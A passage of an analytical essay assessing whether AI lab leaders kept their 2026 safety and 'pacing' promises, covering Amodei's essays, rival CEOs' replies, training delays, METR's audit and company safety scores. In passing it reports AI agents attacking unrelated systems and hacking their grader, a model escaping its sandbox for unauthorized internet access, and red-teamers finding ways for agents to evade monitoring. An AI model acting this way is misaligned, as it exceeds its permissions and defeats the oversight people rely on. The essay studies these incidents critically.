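
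### A resignation and an essay

Pressure to slow down had come first from the companies' own staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs, including Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to slow down, because they thought every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

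In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Coxon gave up his job to say this, which is good evidence that he believed it but not that he was right.

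Amodei (2026) published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, days later, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He thought this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results if it went unchecked.

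Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and that every lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

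Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

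Anthropic committed only to the first step. It did not promise to delay or slow any training, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asked for time and offered a way to verify that companies used it well.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when Musk signed the letter asking for one. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His explanation for changing his position is reasonable because other people can check whether the models have changed as he describes.

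Amodei said democracies should slow down by no more than the lead their companies had over China's. At Asilomar, Bostrom had made a similar point about the leading developer. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described the agreements with China that Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

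### The replies

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports when Musk, Altman and Hassabis replied to the essay. Musk quoted it on X an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that, although the details still needed work, "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

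Neither Musk nor Hassabis made any promises. In July, Musk had opposed pressing a stop button, and he did not explain why he had changed his mind. There is also no sign that he tried to end Anthropic's contract for his Memphis chips. Hassabis's reply was more guarded and fits what he has said since 2017, but he did not name any measure that Google would take.

Altman did make one promise. In the rest of his post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". He set no date and said only that OpenAI would have more to share soon.

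Altman went further in the following days. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety measures "have significant costs", and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This was a clear change from his Senate testimony of May 2025. ABC News also reported that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That made it harder for him to blame Congress later if OpenAI did nothing.

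OpenAI could fairly say it had not just followed Anthropic. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if they slowed the progress of its own models.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised the usual objection that China would catch up, but he also proposed a useful test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Berkowitz quoted him as saying, people would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick for the election season. The midterms were then seven weeks away.

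### Delays, dismissals and new models

OpenAI was the first to delay training. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI put off training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The two reports may describe one long slowdown or two separate ones.

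If OpenAI stopped in August, it deserves credit for slowing down before doing so was popular, but the September agreement can't have caused the delay. In either case, OpenAI was reacting to its own failure. A company that has just lost control of a model has good reasons to stop and repair its security, whatever it thinks about pacing in general.

Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision delayed a sale investors had expected to be enormous. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and outsiders have only Altman's word that safety was the reason for this delay.

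On September 29 the labs and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The labs pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On December 3 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

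The accord was broader than the September replies because it included Meta, whose chief executive had rejected a coordinated slowdown, and SpaceX, whose AI unit had lost much of its safety staff. But an auditor can only report on how a company works, and none of these deadlines requires anyone to train models more slowly.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

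The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

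Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages in question. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But less than a month earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. The dismissals could create that fear even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

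OpenAI does have evidence on its side. It had given two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to test the system that monitors its internal agents. On October 22, METR published the embarrassing results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. A company determined to hide its problems from METR would probably not have given its researcher this access.

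The labs kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google's AI chief had just endorsed slowing down, but on November 18 the company released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis headlined its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

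The improvements were large as well as frequent. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's previous leading model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21 percent to that standard.

These releases did not break any promise. Amodei had said that progress would continue, and a model released in November may have finished most of its training before he wrote the essay. A slowdown that began in September would first affect training schedules, which companies rarely publish, and would affect products only months later. Still, the products showed no sign that the industry's leaders had agreed to slow down.

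### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic acted on its promise about evaluators in October, when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In its announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess.

The promise was less of a change than it sounded. METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and some of its staff had been inside the company since August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study appeared on November 5 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

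Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

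METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests.

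Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason fits with pacing, since publishing research secrets would speed up the whole field, but a company that cared only about its competitive position would have removed the same things.

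The study supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, but it does not show whether Anthropic slowed down after he gave it. METR calculated an average growth rate for the whole period since October 2025, and only the last six or seven weeks of its visit came after the essay. Even if Anthropic had cut its pace sharply in mid-September, the average would barely have changed, especially as the models tested that autumn came from earlier work. METR also left a month before Anthropic announced any delay in training.

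METR had planned a different measurement that might have helped, a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Repeating that check over time would show whether the company was using its resources as Amodei said it should. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, as Bot Mutiny reported. This is the hardest of Anthropic's actions that autumn to reconcile with an essay about letting outsiders verify a company's commitments.

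The study also affects how Anthropic applies its own safety policy, which has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing it would not necessarily force Anthropic to delay anything, because its remaining firm promises also depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are.

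Cotra guessed that researchers' work would have to speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms multiplied by more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. She guessed higher than this because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She called the tenfold figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If she is roughly right, a lab can slow itself down considerably just by limiting which AI models its researchers may use.

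### The announcements of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei described a small version of such a limit, which he called experimental. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to improve the alignment of the company's models and the security around their weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

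Anthropic did much of what Sacks's dare called for. Four weeks after the elections, it delayed a major training run on its own, without waiting for a law, even though in February it had dropped its general promise to pause.

The waiting period is less impressive. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic introduced its previous leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If strong new models keep arriving about every two months, a wait of 60 days or more would largely stop each one from helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would leave each model about three quarters of that time to help, and researchers would keep using the older models in the meantime. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a company starts using a model internally, but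 the difference between the two rules is clearly large.

Someone can consistently support a strict rule for everyone while following a weaker one alone, because a strict rule would hurt Anthropic more if Google and OpenAI ignored it. But Amodei did not have to choose a period so much shorter than the one he thinks necessary, and he has not shown that 14 days is the longest period Anthropic could manage.

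Anthropic had meanwhile begun selling shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported that the company's November 2 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing fast, so it will find a long delay harder to bear than a short one. Parekh reported that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's rise is only weak evidence that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious sacrifice.

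Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quoted in a piece with the same title. The first was that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second was that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

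The second principle is very close to the checkpoint Altman proposed in 2015. He had moved away from that position in 2024 and 2025, then returned to something like it. Brockman's signature is more surprising because he had donated to a committee that opposes state regulation of AI.

The first principle is too vague to restrain anyone. Altman said the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures, but the two principles don't say what the limits are now or who would raise them. Downes called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is too harsh about the thresholds, which could bind OpenAI if it fixed them in advance. But he is right that a company can move a limit that has no number or referee whenever it reaches it.

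Altman set himself a more demanding standard at the UN Security Council in early November. He said developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. If OpenAI takes that standard seriously, it should be able to show such a case for every large model it trains from now on.

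### What the slowdown has cost so far

The table separates the acts that cost their companies something from those that cost little or nothing.

| Act | Cost by early December | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements | None | SpaceX or Google delays a training run |
| OpenAI's training delay | Time on its most powerful models, after a security failure that gave it other reasons to stop | It makes the case for human control before its next large run |
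| OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 | Later access to public investors' money | It completes the safety work it gave as the reason |
| The White House accord | Little until companies hire auditors | The auditors are independent and publish what they find |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Some secrecy, limited by its right to redact | METR gets to check how Anthropic divides its computing power |
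| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Anthropic waits longer if its security or alignment work is unfinished in January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Up to 14 days of a new model's help with research | Anthropic makes the rule permanent and longer |
| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits | None | OpenAI names a limit and stops at it |

Even the largest of these sacrifices are hard to measure. During its delay, Anthropic could still use its chips to serve customers or improve existing models. But if METR's central estimate is right, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equaled about three months at the older pace.

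Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, doubted in September that voluntary measures would achieve much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei believes what he writes, but argued that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic then went public. Karpf trusts Altman less than he trusts Amodei, but OpenAI postponed its share sale.

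Karpf's best argument was that evaluators without government power behind them would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expected evaluators who sat beside Anthropic's staff and did similar work for a fraction of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there.

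METR's study gives Karpf some support. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, which is good practice, but it could not stop Anthropic from redacting its evidence or dropping part of its plan. METR noted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies, but criticized them anyway. It is therefore not yet the captured auditor Karpf predicted, though it depends on the goodwill of the company it checks.

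Amodei's defenders can cite September 12 as an example of the imitation his "Race to the Top" relies on. Within three hours of Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and within three weeks the White House had persuaded the labs to agree to something similar. Few of Anthropic's earlier practices spread so quickly. They can also reasonably argue that one company can't slow the frontier by itself while Google is releasing a new model every couple of weeks. If Anthropic stopped for a year, it would lose the influence that made the others respond.

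In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices. He objected that they also copy its speed, because Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. He thought this trade-off would be worthwhile only if the practices were nearly adequate, and he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also pointed to Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep much of its influence, which weakens the case for staying at the front. Mowshowitz nevertheless supported Amodei's proposals to keep companies liable for harm and to let states pass stronger laws.

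How much credit the delays deserve depends largely on how much time safety work needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and six weeks is a small but noticeable part of that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks many years are necessary, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He also wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody outside the company could tell when the promise required it to stop.

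## Comparisons with other warners, other company leaders and other kinds of promise

Nobody can know how Altman or Musk would have behaved if they had never gained power over AI. The closest comparisons are with people who gave similar warnings without running a large AI company, and with companies whose leaders never gave such warnings. Research on election pledges and corporate statements gives some idea of how often people in other fields keep their promises.

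### Warners who never ran a large AI company

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote Hawking's spring 2014 essay. Both backed the January 2015 open letter, which asked only for research. Both also signed the March 2023 letter asking labs to pause and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. The remedies they proposed changed about as much as the lab leaders' did, but theirs became stricter as AI improved, while Altman's and Musk's had become weaker by the summer of 2026.

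Neither Russell nor Tegmark owned a company that a pause or a ban would have hurt. Russell would have kept his job as a professor if a government had stopped a training run, and Tegmark's institute raises its money from people who worry about such risks. They therefore had little to lose by continuing to warn. They may be entirely sincere, but nobody has tested their beliefs as severely as the Pentagon tested Amodei's in February 2026.

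Bostrom had no AI company to protect either, but he moved in the other direction. In November 2023 he told UnHerd he was a little worried that public fear might go too far and prevent advanced AI from ever being built. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, he compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Counting only the interests of people alive now, who will otherwise die of age or illness, he found that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan was to move quickly until the technology was nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. His proposal has changed less than his tone, since at Asilomar in 2017 he had also hoped for a slowdown of a few months near the end.

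Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had more at stake than the others. He co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute and has funded much safety research. He also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, hoping to increase the influence of safety concerns inside the labs. In April 2023 Semafor reported that he thought he had failed. A month earlier he had signed the pause letter, although a pause could have held back Anthropic. His signature is therefore better evidence of belief than Musk's, because Musk's new company had little to lose.

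Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company said it would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion. His plan removes the pressure to ship products, but the investors still expect a return, and the company adds another competitor to the AI race. In late 2025 he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. In July 2026 he signed the employees' letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. His beliefs have been steady, but for as long as he has been giving warnings, he has worked at companies that build the technology he warns about.

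### Bengio's late change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, became alarmed much later. He signed the mild 2015 letter but kept playing down the danger for years. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published on October 8, 2026, he admitted to "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue the work he loved. He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time.

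The release of ChatGPT changed Yoshua Bengio's mind. He co-signed the pause letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*) and redirected his research toward safety in 2023. His language has since become much stronger. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

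In his October 8 letter, Bengio also directly attacks the race argument. He rejects the claim that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and each American company's belief that only it would use the result morally. He thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. He accepts that shareholders and competitors constrain Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but writes that their actions are "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He quotes Coxon, who described a sense of resignation among Anthropic's staff, and urges researchers who put safety first to leave.

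He doesn't condemn everyone who stays at the labs. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument for staying. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

The letter is also a recruitment notice. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote in its launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, that people are playing Russian roulette with children's future, a comparison that Bostrom's 2026 paper explicitly rejects. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. He therefore gains staff and money if researchers believe that the labs cannot be reformed.

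Like OpenAI in 2015, LawZero is a non-profit without shareholders, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, distrusts the leading labs and wants to build something better. OpenAI changed when it needed billions of dollars. Public money may protect LawZero from the same pressure, but governments have their own demands, and nobody will know how Bengio responds until he has to choose between his principles and the money. Critics of his technical approach also fear that it will arrive too late to matter, which could tempt him to hurry.

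### Whether having less to lose explains the difference

Russell and Tegmark fit the theory that people stay strict when they have nothing to lose by it. But Tallinn signed the pause letter while he had money invested in an AI lab, and Bostrom became more relaxed about the speed of AI development even though he didn't own a lab. These six people are not a random sample, so their cases can weaken a simple theory but can't show how much money matters.

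Bengio's confession suggests that the theory defines interests too narrowly. He had a reputation and a life's work to protect when he dismissed the danger, even though he ran no frontier lab. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked how generally rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly about AI risk. If his account of himself is right, researchers may avoid an unwelcome conclusion even when they own no shares in a company.

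### Two attempts to score the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies led by early warners with companies whose leaders never gave such warnings. Its fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The institute used public documents and press reports from before June 3, 2026, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

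Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They applied absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4 points and a C as 2.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower question, whether sixteen companies kept eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and answered them using only what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company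 separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Company | Early warner in charge of its AI | Safety Index, July 2026 | White House commitments met, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | 2.66 (C+) | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | Altman | 2.28 (C) | 83.3% |
| Google (for the Index, Google DeepMind) | Hassabis | 2.01 (C) | 76.7% |
| xAI | Musk | 0.65 (F) | Not a signatory |
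| Meta | None | 1.32 (D+) | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Suleyman, from March 2024 | Not graded | 73.3% |
| Amazon | None | Not graded | 66.7% |
| Z.ai | None | 0.88 (D-) | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | 0.87 (D-) | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.47 (F) | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | None | 0.33 (F) | Not a signatory |

Among the other signatories, IBM met 53.3 percent of the commitments, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 percent each, and Cohere 43.4 percent. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each met 36.7 percent. Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, met 13.3 percent. The average across all signatories was about 53 percent.

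### What the scores say about warners

The four warner-led companies in the Index did better on average than the other five, scoring 1.90 against 0.77. However, the second group includes three Chinese companies, which work under different rules and customs of disclosure, and a much smaller French one. Meta is a fairer comparison, because it is American and rich and has built leading models of its own. Zuckerberg also criticized Musk's warnings in 2017. Meta scores well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but twice as high as xAI.

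Meta has also overtaken xAI. In the 2024 edition of the Index, Meta received an F and xAI a D-, as United Nations University reported. By July 2026, Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had fallen to an F. The Index changed somewhat between editions, but reviewers also credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and criticized xAI for Grok's sexual images of real people, for "gaping holes" in its testing and for having no one with clear authority to stop a release. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey.

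xAI did no better than Meta, so Musk's 2014 warning was not a reliable sign of how he would run an AI company. The scores of the other three labs suggest that warnings and safety practices often go together, but they don't show that one causes the other. Safety-minded researchers wanted to work at labs whose leaders took the danger seriously, and their presence may explain much of the difference.

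The labs look more alike in whether they kept their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. A famous warner led three of the four companies. Early warnings may predict that a company will write a better safety framework, but here they did not predict that it would keep the hardest part, the commitment to pause.

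Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also saw a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between what leaders say and what their companies do. They thought Google had been "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's public statements. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risk, so the company had no such gap, but it still finished last.

The advantage is much smaller in the White House scores. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Google and Microsoft differ by a single yes-or-no answer, so changing a few debatable judgments could reorder the whole group. The gap is larger between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent, probably because the members were larger and had more safety staff.

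Inflection met only 11 of the 30 criteria, even though Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who signed the early letters, ran the company when it accepted the commitments. This weakens the case for crediting the warners. However, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff in March 2024, so by the end of that year few people remained at Inflection to carry out the promises or write about them.

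### The limits of scoring what companies publish

Both scoring projects reward disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no public evidence, even though a company might have kept its promise privately. This matters for the commitment to protect model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was about 17 percent.

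The method can also produce generous scores. Companies that make no images or audio automatically received points for watermarking them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, so Leike's public complaint in May 2024 that OpenAI neglected safety could not affect the company's score. OpenAI still did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because companies may have signed up to things they already did.

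The Index's graders could use journalism and court cases, which makes it harder for a company to raise its grade just by publishing more. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must usually assume official reports are true and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. A lab whose leader talks constantly about danger is likely to publish a lot about safety, which gives it an advantage in any such comparison.

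One indicator raises a company's score if its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, which makes the Index partly circular as a test of whether warners behave better. The effect on the ranking is small. Leaving out the whole area that contains this indicator and averaging the published letter grades for the other five keeps Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the top four, in the same order, and xAI in seventh place.

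The institute and its graders are not neutral either. The institute organized the 2015 and 2023 letters and took $10 million from Musk. Russell, one of the graders, had just been a witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose lawyer OpenAI had subpoenaed. Yet OpenAI came second and Musk's company got a failing grade, the opposite of what these connections would suggest. In a 2024 article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Tegmark insists that the purpose is "not to shame anybody", although shaming companies is the only way the institute can penalize them through the Index.

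### Election pledges

Political parties also make promises before they have power. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties keep their word more often than most people think. Using a slightly smaller version of the same data, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) reported that parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their 8,547 pledges. The figure was 86 percent for British governments, which ruled alone with parliamentary majorities, and a little over 60 percent for American presidents' parties.

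The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether it had come true. They counted a promise to cut a particular tax but not "we support fair treatment for all." By that standard, most of what the early warners said was rhetoric. Altman's call for a new agency might count, because the definition includes outcomes that a party clearly supports. But he was more like an opposition party than a government, because he could not create the agency himself.

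Opposition parties' pledges often come true anyway, as 45 percent did in Germany, because governments adopt popular ideas. Some of the governing parties' pledges would also have come true whoever won, so their 59 percent rate does not measure honesty alone. That rate is close to the 53 percent average for the White House commitments only by chance, because the scoring of those commitments used a different method and gave some points automatically.

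The study also found that the odds of keeping a pledge were about half as high for parties that had never governed as for parties already in office. For example, if a party in office had a 60 percent chance of keeping a pledge, a party that had never governed would have a chance of about 43 percent. The effect was weaker and statistically uncertain in coalition governments alone. Thomson and colleagues suggest that parties that have never governed may not expect to win and so promise things that are hard to deliver. The early warners were in a similar position in 2015, when few of them can have expected to run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

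Sharing power also made promises harder to keep. A coalition party's odds of keeping a promise were only about a third of those of a party governing alone with a majority. No lab leader controls AI alone either, and all of them blame competitors for at least some of their changes. The comparison partly supports that excuse, but a coalition partner can block a law, whereas no rival can stop Anthropic from pausing its own training.

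Parties did much better with promises not to change an existing policy, fulfilling 89 percent of them. Anthropic's record is similar. It defended two restrictions that were already in its military contracts, but failed to keep a promise to stop training, which would have required a sharp break with what it was doing.

The biggest difference between governing parties and lab leaders is accountability. A party must face voters again within a few years, and its opponents are eager to remind them of what it promised. Lab leaders have no such deadline, which is a reason to expect them to keep fewer of their promises, though nobody has counted enough promises to say how many fewer.

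### The Business Roundtable's statement

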